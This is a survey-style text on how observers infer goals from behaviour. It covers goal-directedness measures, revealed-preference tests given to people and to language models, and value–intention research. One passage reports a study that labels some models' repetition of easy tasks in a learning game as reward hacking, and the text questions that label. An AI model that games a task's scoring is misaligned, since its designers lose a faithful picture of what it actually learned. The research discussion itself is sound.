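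The result also depends on which goals and planners the observer includes. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent models with a fixed goal scored 92.1, while the device models scored 64.5 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues let the agent models switch goals occasionally, they scored 30.3, much better than the device models. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, but the list of goals did not include "avoid walls".

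Adding every possible program to the list would not settle whether a system is an agent or a device. A device model can contain a small interpreter that runs any agent model, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that interpreter to the description. Penalising computing time weakens this effect but can make everything look like an agent if the agent models' planning is exempt from the penalty. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to the observer. They also count AlphaGo's move-choosing network as a natural case for the intentional stance, even when it runs without search, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. Their method therefore detects as-if goals, and a high score is not evidence of an explicit goal.

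### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much a goal improves an observer's predictions over guessing at random. In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8.

The observer begins by choosing a utility function, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For every level of average utility the mouse could achieve, he then finds the most random policy that achieves it. He uses the most random one so as to assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. In this example all these policies have the form

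P(approach) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows it approaches the cheese more reliably.

Next the observer keeps whichever of these policies best predicts the real mouse. That policy has P(approach) = 0.8, so e^(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2, or about 0.69. Its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Finally, the observer subtracts the score of a uniform guess, ln 0.5 = −0.69, which leaves 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

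A score of 0.19 nats means that knowing the goal raises the probability the observer gives to a typical move by about 21% compared with a coin toss. For the perfect mouse, knowing the goal doubles that probability. A mouse that always turns left is just as predictable, but it scores zero for this goal because the cheese has no effect on where it goes.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The best predictor of its behaviour is a policy with a β of minus infinity. As with the tea drinker, there are two possible explanations: the mouse could hate cheese, or it could love cheese and choose perversely. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could carry a minus sign when a system does worse than chance. An observer who only wants predictions can keep β along with the score, since the sign of β shows which way the mouse will run.

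An observer who doesn't know the utility function can try every utility function over some chosen outcome and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid with a cliff, a gusty wind and a goal region of one to four squares. As they enlarged the region, the score for the true goal fell, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true goal, for which they were optimal.

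The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer chooses. If the observer lets utility depend on the system's own actions, every policy that never randomises gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. They therefore treat the score as evidence from the chosen variables only, and they warn that it describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different move at the start takes them to different parts of the grid.

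### Measuring goals through training

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* avoids some of this computation by comparing processes that could have produced a policy. One process picks a policy at random. Another picks a random reward function and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A third does the same with rewards in only a few states, which favours policies that plan far ahead. The measure is the policy's probability under a more goal-directed process divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. In practice, a classifier trained on policies from both processes estimates this ratio.

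In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, since policies made to earn reward tended to move on to states with more options. In the same paper, copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, were fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Some learned from a single random token (a word or piece of a word) in each text and others from every token. A classifier using the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart, even on a different set of problems.

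The language-model result is weak evidence about goals. It shows that the amount of feedback in training affects a model's internals, but it doesn't show that a model trained on one token per text pursues a goal more than the others do, or that a high score helps predict what a model will do.

### Whether the measurement is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

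Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples do little to weaken the case for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The measure gives a score of zero to three of them: a mouse looking for cheese where there is none, a stone that craves cheese, and a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that random behaviour would count as pursuing a goal in these cases, because it does as well as any other strategy. But when every policy earns the same utility, the most random policy that earns it is uniform, so it predicts behaviour no better than a uniform guess. A score of zero here means that the behaviour provides no evidence either way. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly reply that the black hole case depends on how the observer sets up the model. An observer who treats a fall to the left as a different outcome from a fall to the right could get a positive score.

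Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or just to stop being hungry, and the same runs fit all of these goals. MacDermott and colleagues themselves prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A mouse that wants to eat tomorrow will score at least as high for holding the cheese tonight, so the score can't show which of the two it wants for its own sake.

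Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is harder when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of choices.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a reason for caution about using raw weights, but it doesn't refute methods that use activations, as the LLaMA experiment did. They also mention a measure that adjusts for a system's capabilities, which would help distinguish a mouse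 that can't reach the cheese from one that doesn't want it.

Their conclusion is less damaging to prediction than it sounds, because a forecaster needs a model that fits the system, and he can check whether it does. They say they are open to using these measures as practical tools. The serious problem is that "wants cheese" and "wants something yellow" fit the system's current behaviour equally well but will give different forecasts when someone puts a lemon in the maze.

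### When the goal is known and the environment changes

An observer who knows a system's goal exactly may still be unable to predict what the system will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this under assumptions that make prediction easier. The system always takes the action it expects to be best, and it has learned exactly what each action leads to in its training environment. The observer sees all of this, including the utility the system gets.

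Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, two with blood pressure at level 1 and three at level 0. In training, treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Doctors now want to use the system on patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. One causal model of the disease implies that B will work for 80% of these patients and A for 20%. Another implies that A will work for 80% and B for 40%. Both models fit the training data perfectly because they disagree only about how the three level-0 types would respond at level 1, which nobody has observed. The system could have learned either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

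Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after someone fixes a variable like this. The condition is easiest to follow when the decision doesn't affect the variable and the system has no other information about the patient. Let *q* be the share of training cases in which the variable already had its new value. Let *a* and *b* be the average utilities of the better and the worse decision in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can rule out the worse decision only if

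*q*(*a* − *b*) > 1 − *q*.

The right-hand side allows for the possibility that the worse decision always succeeds and the better one always fails in every unseen case. For the medical AI, *q* is 0.4, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, so the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. If the new value occurred in half the training cases or fewer, no difference in utility is large enough to satisfy the inequality. If it occurred in 90% of them, a difference of just over 0.11 is enough.

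Weaker assumptions make the forecast worse. With exact knowledge, the observer can be sure that the system expects B to be at most 0.4 worse than A. If the system's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly off, that figure rises to 0.55 in one calculation. If the system pursues a proxy that is present at least 90% of the time when the patient recovers, it rises to 0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the system's real goal relates to the recorded one, it rises to 1, and the observer learns nothing from the behaviour. The figure is also 1 if the system learns that something about the environment has changed but not how.

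These theorems limit certainty, but a forecaster who finds one causal model more plausible than another can still make a sensible prediction. The theorems don't show how often such predictions would be wrong. Knowing which variables influence which, or observing the system in several environments, also narrows the range of possibilities.

### Letting the observer choose the experiments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can design the environments in which an agent acts, as a psychologist designs mazes for a mouse. They separate two reasons why the observer might fail to identify the agent's reward function. First, some reward functions express the same preferences on different scales. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every environment, so no experiment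 can distinguish them, and there is no need to. Second, reward functions that express different preferences can lead to the same behaviour in the environment observed so far, but the observer can distinguish these by watching the agent in new environments.

An observer who chooses the agent's options can measure its goals quickly. Suppose an agent's worst state is worth 0 to it and its best state 1, and the observer wants to value a third. He offers the agent either the third state for certain or a 50% chance of the best state and otherwise the worst. If the agent takes the certain option, the third state is worth at least 0.5. He then offers a 75% chance, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten choices determine the value to within a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set up any environment needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the whole reward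 function, unless the agent is indifferent to everything. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up, also uses several tasks, with the aim of applying what the observer learns to new ones.

Experiments partly answer Rajcic and Søgaard. An experimenter who replaces the cheese with a lemon will find out whether the mouse wanted cheese or something yellow. Experimenters can test any distinction this way, as long as they think of it. Experiments also help with the limits that Bellot and colleagues found, since a trial on patients who take the second drug would show directly which treatment the medical AI chooses.

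Even with ideal experiments, an observer must assume something about how an agent plans in order to infer its goals. Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. An agent that always chose the worst option by the opposite reward function would make the same choices, so, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, no series of experiments could distinguish the two.

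### Conditions for an informative goal attribution

Together, these results set five conditions that a goal attribution must meet to help an observer predict what a system will do next.

- The goal concerns outcomes that the system can affect, and the observer chose the list of candidate goals without tailoring it to the behaviour. If utility can depend on the actions themselves, some goal will fit any fixed policy perfectly.
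- The observer states how the system turns a goal into actions, including the errors he expects. Behaviour alone can't confirm this assumption, so he needs some other support for it, such as knowledge of how the system works inside.
- The goal predicts better than both a mechanical rule and a uniform guess. The random path on the grid shows why he needs both comparisons.
- The system has faced situations in which the goal and its closest rivals recommend different actions. Until then, he should attribute the whole group of goals that fit and make only the predictions they share.
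- The observer knows what has changed in the new environment and has reason to think he knows what the system believes about it. For a guarantee, the new conditions must have been common in the behaviour he watched, or he must know enough about the causes at work to fill the gap.

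## Budget-choice tests given to people and to language models

One standard way economists learn about people's goals is to give them a budget and change the prices. In a typical experiment, a person divides 100 points between two accounts for 25 or 50 rounds, with new prices each round. Economists then use a theorem to check whether any utility function fits all of the person's choices. Since 2023, researchers have given the same tests to language models, and some models have scored higher than people. But a high score only means that some utility function fits the choices an agent has already made, not that a forecaster can predict the next one.

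### A shopper whose choices fit no utility function

Suppose a shopper has £10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost £1 and pears £2, she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. The next week apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

In the first week, the second week's basket of 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost £8, and the other £2 would have bought a third pear. She chose 2 apples and 4 pears instead of 4 apples and 3 pears. If she likes more fruit better than less, she must prefer the first week's basket to the second week's. But in the second week, the first basket would also have cost £8, leaving enough for another apple, and she turned that down too. So she must also prefer the second basket to the first, and no utility function can give each basket a higher number than the other.

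The argument must assume that more fruit is better, because a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases. It also assumes that her utility depends only on the fruit, whichever week she buys it in. This rules out utility functions over whole histories, like the one for Shah's twitching robot, so the shopper can fail the test.

The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. When a shopper buys basket A on a day when basket B costs no more, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If she also reveals that she likes B at least as much as C, she should like A at least as much as C, and so on along a chain of any length. GARP requires that whenever a chain runs from A to C, A cost at least as much as C on the day she bought C. Otherwise she could have had A that day with money to spare. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved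 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits all of them. (Concave means, roughly, that she values a mixture of two equally good baskets at least as much as either.)

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so economists usually report a score called the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, they count a basket as turned down only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. The score is the largest *e* at which no violation remains. Our shopper spent £10 each week and turned down a basket that cost £8, so her score is 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One interpretation is that her inconsistency wastes up to 20% of her budget.

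Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead calculate how much money a trader could make from her. He buys each basket in the week when it costs £8 and sells it to her for £10 in the week when she buys it. He makes £4 on sales of £20, so her money pump index is also 20%.

The two measures can disagree about longer cycles, because the efficiency score depends only on the weakest link in a cycle while the money pump index adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues construct an example of three purchases that have an efficiency score of 1, even though the trader could take almost everything the shopper spends. This happens when a basket she turned down cost exactly as much as the one she bought, so the slightest reduction in *e* breaks the cycle. *Revealed Rationality* shows that purchases can score 1 while violating GARP only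 if there are such exact ties, which have zero probability when prices vary at random.

A good score also means little if random choices would do as well. Someone whose income changes while prices stay the same can never violate GARP, whatever she buys. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on prices, randomly drawn purchases become almost certain to pass as the number of goods grows. Researchers therefore need prices that vary a lot, and they usually compare their subjects with simulated shoppers who choose at random.

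### People in experiments and in supermarkets

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave the test to 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts at varying prices. They knew that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to do so. Each person was paid for one randomly picked choice, at €0.25 per point.

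Scores varied widely. Younger people and those with more education or income were more consistent on average. Among people mainly responsible for their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and occupation. The score measures how well someone makes decisions, whatever she wants, so a forecaster could not use it to tell whether she prefers safe or risky investments.

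*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's average scores in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980 for choices about risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for choices about sharing money. Choi and colleagues list several reasons why people score below 1. People miscalculate, click in the wrong place, or use a simple rule because working out the best choice takes too much effort. Their preferences can also depend on something that changes between rounds and that the economist hasn't recorded. Only this last case involves a fixed goal that would predict their choices, and the economist would need more data to find it. Choi and colleagues also note that simple rules can make people more consistent, in which case the utility function that fits their choices may not be what they care about.

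Echenique and colleagues studied what people buy with their own money, using checkout data from four supermarkets on fourteen kinds of food. The data covered 494 households in a city in the American Midwest from June 1991 to June 1993. Of these households, 396 violated GARP at least once. The violations were mostly small, with a money pump index of around 6% of food spending, or about $12.80 a month. Small errors in the recorded prices could explain violations of this size, so Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent. However, their statistical test tends to miss real inconsistency.

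In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) analysed every barcode that 1,664 Danish households scanned in 2015. They conclude that the average household wastes almost half its day-to-day budget, a much less flattering result than earlier studies gave. Earlier researchers had combined purchases into months and broad categories, because a shop's records show no price for something the household did not buy. Crawford and Pless argue that combining purchases requires strong assumptions and makes the results less clear. But 98% of the prices are missing from their own data, so their figure must also depend on how they handle the gaps. They find that households who report stress or worry about money choose more consistently, and take this as evidence that the measure reflects something real about people. That may well be right, but it does not show that the true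 waste is close to half.

### Few people maximise expected utility

GARP is a weak requirement, since it allows any utility function that increases with quantity. The arguments about advanced AI concern expected utility, which requires much more. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) shows how much worse people do on the stricter test by reanalysing an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three possible states. People knew that the second state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two.

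Someone can satisfy GARP in this experiment and still fail to maximise expected utility. Suppose the first asset is the cheapest and the third the most expensive, and she buys more of the second than of either other asset. If she is maximising expected utility, she must think the first state less likely than 1/3, or she would have bought more of the cheaper asset. When the first and third prices are swapped, she again buys the second asset most, so she must also think the third state less likely than 1/3. But the two probabilities must add up to 2/3, so they can't both be below 1/3. She is avoiding the assets whose odds she doesn't know. A utility function can fit these choices, but expected utility with a single set of probabilities cannot.

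Of the 154 people, 20 satisfied GARP perfectly and none perfectly maximised expected utility. Perfection is a harsh standard over 50 choices, so near misses are also worth counting, and 28.6% of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility. That share rose to 50% when each person was scored on whichever of two looser theories fitted them better. The best theory differed from person to person, so a forecaster who used the same one for everybody would describe many of them badly.

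### GPT-3.5 in four kinds of choice

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave budget choices to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each round, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The model completed 100 runs of 25 rounds for each pair. Chen and colleagues also recruited 347 Americans and randomly assigned them to the same task or to one of two variations on it.

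The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP. GPT-3.5 had no violations in 81 to 95 of its 100 runs, depending on the goods. Its average score was higher than people's in all four domains.

| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with reworded prices | GPT-3.5 with eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
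| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The last two columns show that GPT-3.5's consistency depended on how the choices were presented. The original prompt gave prices as "1 point = X units". Chen and colleagues changed this to "Y points = 1 unit", which leaves the budget the same. GPT-3.5's scores fell in every domain, and 88% of its runs on sharing money with a stranger scored below 0.9. Its scores also fell when it had to pick from a list of eleven options on the budget line. Both changes also made people less consistent, but the effect was smaller. Changing the model's randomness setting or telling it to answer as a woman, a child or a college graduate made no significant difference.

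Chen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar situations GPT-3.5 falls back on phrases that are common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". Their estimates of its preferences suggest that it may have used a simple rule with the original wording as well. They fitted a utility function with two numbers: the weight on one of the goods, and how readily the model would trade one good for the other. The weight was 0.51 for risk, 0.50 for money today, 0.51 for money kept for itself and 0.50 for meat. The second number was between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four cases. People's preferences varied much more with the goods. For instance, they put a weight of 0.74 on their own money against a stranger's, but only 0.51 on money today.

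A simple rule, dividing the points in proportion to the two exchange rates in the prompt, would produce almost exactly the model's numbers. If a point bought 0.8 units of one good or 0.4 units of the other, a system following the rule would spend 67 points on the first and 33 on the second. This maximises the sum of the square roots of the two quantities, which corresponds to 0.5 for both numbers. The system would therefore act as if it had that goal and score a perfect 1, without taking any account of whether it was buying tomatoes or giving money to a stranger. The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 worked this way.

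### Newer models and changes of wording

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on risk and on sharing money with four later models, again with 100 runs of 25 rounds. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were large models, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were small ones that anyone could download. These are the average scores for choices about risk:

| Model | One question at a time | All 25 questions at once | Multiple choice |
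|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

Unlike the larger models, the small ones still had GPT-3.5's difficulty with lists of options. Wang and colleagues don't report any tests with reworded prices, so their results don't show whether the larger models still had GPT-3.5's difficulty with those.

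The models also played simple games about sharing money and taking risks. GPT-4o was even easier to predict in these games than one would expect from its score. When it could divide $100 with another player, it gave away exactly half in all 100 runs. But the four models' choices often changed with the prompt. Giving a model a persona, such as an occupation, did not significantly change its consistency in the budget test, but it significantly changed 36% of the results in the games. Switching to multiple choice changed 55% of them. So a model can be perfectly consistent within each conversation while its preferences differ from one conversation to the next. A forecaster who inferred GPT-4o's utility function under one prompt would need to check it again before using it under another.

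A budget-choice test of 100 people has 100 separate subjects, but 100 conversations with a language model are all with one system, which may take on a different character in each. It is therefore unclear whose preferences the test measures. *Revealed Rationality* recommends fixing the model's role within each set of questions and testing for consistency only within that role. This makes the score easier to interpret but doesn't show which role the model will take when someone uses it.

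Evidence on 2026 models comes mostly from other kinds of choice. An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on 28 pairs of gambles. In each pair, one gamble offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a smaller chance of a large one. The model chose between the two in one conversation and put a price on each in another. The models often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, even at their highest reasoning settings. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s. No single value for each gamble fits both answers, so predicting a model's choices from its prices would often give the wrong answer.

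Models also don't necessarily become more like ideal maximisers as they improve. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models with many of the experiments that economists and psychologists designed to reveal human biases. In the tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that the choices of ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 were generally transitive, and that all the violations were in the versions trained for conversation.

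Framing also affects these choices. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models prefer to split money equally, and more strongly than people do in similar experiments. Hiding the social context of the task shifted the models' choices towards the larger payoff. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews tests of this kind and concludes that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

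### How little a perfect score predicts

Even when someone is perfectly consistent, her past choices may leave many possibilities for the next one. Suppose apples and pears both cost £1, and a shopper with £10 buys 5 of each. Apples then rise to £2 and she has £15, just enough to buy the same basket again. If she is consistent, she won't now buy more than 5 apples, because any such basket would have cost less than £10 at the old prices, and she has already shown that she prefers 5 of each. But she could still buy any amount from 0 to 5, and her budget allows up to 7½, so consistency rules out only a third of her options. More observations would narrow the range, as would an assumption about the shape of her utility function, but the assumption might be wrong.

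Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, measured how closely consistency and prediction are related in real data. They used the 154 people Dembo and colleagues had studied, whose average efficiency score was 0.87. They gave a forecasting model, Chronos-2, each person's first 35 choices and the prices in the remaining rounds, and had it predict what the person would buy. Amazon had trained Chronos-2 for general use on many kinds of data that change over time. Aguiar and Kashaev tested it both as it was and after further training on simulated choices that satisfied GARP.

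Over the next ten rounds, randomly chosen baskets were an average of 29.8 units away from the real ones. The original program's forecasts were off by 16.8, although it contained no theory of how people shop. Training on consistent shoppers reduced this to 13.9. So the assumption that people maximise utility improved the forecasts, even though 134 of the 154 people violated it. But most of the improvement over random guessing came from finding patterns in people's past choices. Some of the remaining gain may have come from learning how a budget limits choices, rather than from the shoppers' consistency. Aguiar and Kashaev could have separated the two effects by training another copy of the program on shoppers who kept to a budget but chose at random.

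People with higher efficiency scores were only moderately easier to predict. The score's correlation with forecast accuracy was 0.46, so differences in consistency account for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast, accuracy averaged 0.72 for the 20 perfectly consistent people and 0.69 for everyone else. Aguiar and Kashaev conclude that the score isn't reliable enough to decide whose choices to forecast with the retrained program.

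Consistency can also mislead someone who uses a language model to represent a person's wishes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) audits models' estimates of how much people value particular flights, rental flats and hotel rooms. It notes that a model's estimates could pass every consistency test and still be consistently wrong about what the person wants.

### Which goals people and models choose for themselves

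In all these experiments, the researcher sets the reward, which is points, money or food. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with five language models in an alchemy game where players choose their own goals. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions to brew, then selects ingredients in order and learns whether the recipe was right. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and some recipes contain clues to others. After a short practice, players have 144 turns to pursue whichever potions they like. A surprise test then covers all six potions and two new ones.

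People spread their efforts, trying ingredients systematically and learning several recipes, though nobody paid them to learn any. They often went back through the recipes in order. They brewed the potion they had chosen on 40% of turns, compared with 4–8% by chance, and got 64% of the familiar recipes right in the test. Individuals differed a great deal.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game, mainly by choosing easy potions and repeating them, and then did much worse in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed poorly throughout, although it improved when Molinaro and colleagues replaced potions with acrobatic moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people, learning nearly all the recipes and choosing easy potions about as often as they did, but its runs differed from one another much less than people did. Every model's runs typically differed more from the most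 similar person than people did from the person most like them.

Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition reward hacking, which means exploiting a way to score well without doing what the designers intended. That term seems too strong, because nobody had told the models to learn every recipe, and making the same potion again is a reasonable response to praise for making it. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Asking it to think step by step reduced the drop in the test but hardly changed which potions it chose.

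Most of the models are easier to predict than people in one respect, because their choices are narrower. A guess that a player will pick the same potion again would be right 54% of the time for people and more often for most of the models, but it requires no knowledge of the player's goals. Using a model to predict which goals people would choose would often give the wrong answer. Telling Gemini and GPT-5 that they were students in a university study did little to make their choices more like people's.

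Centaur's result is more surprising, because its makers trained it on data from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. It chose easy potions about as often as people did on average, but it succeeded less often and switched potions more often. Most psychology experiments assign participants a goal and record how they pursue it, so a model trained on them may have had very little data on how people choose goals.

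## How well stated values and intentions forecast what people do

Economists who run budget experiments infer people's goals from their choices. For decades, psychologists have instead asked people what matters to them in life, or what they intend to do next week, and compared the answers with their behaviour. The answers help predict what people do, though less than one might expect, and specific plans predict behaviour much better than general ideals.

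### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Psychologists usually report these results as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing someone's stated goal does not improve a straight-line prediction of their behaviour. The square of *r* gives the share of the variance in behaviour that the goal accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%.

Suppose an observer guesses that everyone who cares about a goal more than the median person will act on it more than the median person. If caring and acting are uncorrelated, the observer is right half the time. If both measures follow bell curves, the observer is right about 60% of the time at *r* = 0.3 and 67% at *r* = 0.5. If the observer predicts how often each person will act, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the typical error by only about 5%. A correlation that size could help a health service decide which of 100,000 patients to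 remind about an appointment, but it is little help in predicting what any one patient will do.

### Values and everyday acts

Most research on values uses the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as life goals that apply across situations, such as pleasure, tradition or protecting nature. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) compared people's values with common behaviours that ought to express them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly linked to the matching behaviours. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately linked, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms explain much of the difference. If everyone expects people to keep their promises, those who care little about others will mostly keep theirs too.

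It is harder to predict acts that nobody chose for their connection with a value. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, took a ready-made list of 209 everyday acts, from washing dishes to buying shares. They asked 703 Polish people aged 16 to 72 how often they had done each one in the past year, and about two weeks later gave them a questionnaire on 19 values. These are some of the results after allowing for age and sex:

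| Value | Act | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Listening to a religious programme | 0.37 | 14% |
| Independent thought | Buying a book | 0.32 | 10% |
| Pleasure | Getting drunk | 0.26 | 7% |
| Protecting nature | Changing a habit to help the environment | 0.25 | 6% |
| Protecting nature | Picking up litter | 0.10 | 1% |
| Equality and justice for all | Giving money to charity | 0.05 | Under 1% |

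The first four rows are among the strongest results in the study, and most of the other correlations were much weaker. Respondents reported their own behaviour, which may have inflated the correlations, since people who think of themselves as nature lovers may remember picking up more litter than they did. The answer scale could have lowered them, because its top answer was "more than ten times in the past year", which puts someone who prays every day in the same category as someone who prays once a month.

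The correlation between values and behavior can also be weak because people do the same thing for opposite reasons. One man may work late to get ahead of his colleagues and another to help them. Across many people the effects of the two motives cancel out, even if someone who knew each man well could predict what he would do.

Values may also predict behaviour better among people who care a lot about them. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) found in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that the link between values and self-reported behaviour grew stronger towards the top of the importance scale. The pattern held even for spending on clothes and shoes, which a person's circumstances tightly constrain. So a forecaster learns more from whether someone cares a lot or enormously about tradition than from whether they care very little or not at all.

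### Intentions and later behaviour

An intention is a decision to do something, such as exercising at least five times a week. It is closer to the act than a value is, and it predicts the act better. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 synthesis, cited in McDermott (2016), found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, or 28% of the variance. In the newest review, in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) combine six meta-analyses and report a lower average of 0.42 across 465 studies, or 18% of the variance. At that correlation, by the same calculation as before, an observer using people's intentions to guess whether they will do more than the median person would be right about 64% of the time.

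These are held-out predictions, because the researchers asked about intentions before they recorded the behaviour. They also need to be compared with the simple forecast that people will keep doing what they did before. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation between intention and behaviour fell to 0.22, so intentions accounted for about 5% of the variation that past behaviour did not explain.

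This comparison is slightly biased against intentions. Researchers usually measure past and future behaviour with the same questions, which makes the two look more alike than they are. Past behaviour also reflects goals the person has had for years. A woman who has swum every week since childhood probably likes swimming, but the calculation attributes all the predictive power to her record. So 0.22 measures how much a stated intention improves a prediction when the record is already known, and it underestimates how much goals matter.

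How well intentions predict behaviour also varies with how stable they are. Conner and Norman describe a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were relatively stable, but at only 0.27 among those whose intentions were less stable. In a review of 144 factors that might affect whether people act on their intentions to exercise, stability had the most consistent effect, which appeared in 10 of 13 tests. An observer can therefore ask people about their intentions twice, and put less trust in both answers if they differ.

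A single correlation between intentions and behavior also combines two kinds of error. Some people intend to act and don't, while others act without having intended to. Prestwich (2015) describes how Sheina Orbell and Sheeran separated these errors by sorting people into four groups, according to whether they intended to act and whether they did. A clinic that plans only for the patients who say they will come will have some who don't show up and others who arrive unexpectedly.

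### What happens when researchers change an intention

People who intend to exercise may differ from other people in many ways, such as having more free time or living near a park. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* stresses that a correlation between intention and behaviour therefore doesn't show how much changing someone's intention would change what they do. To measure that, researchers have to change some people's intentions and leave others' alone.

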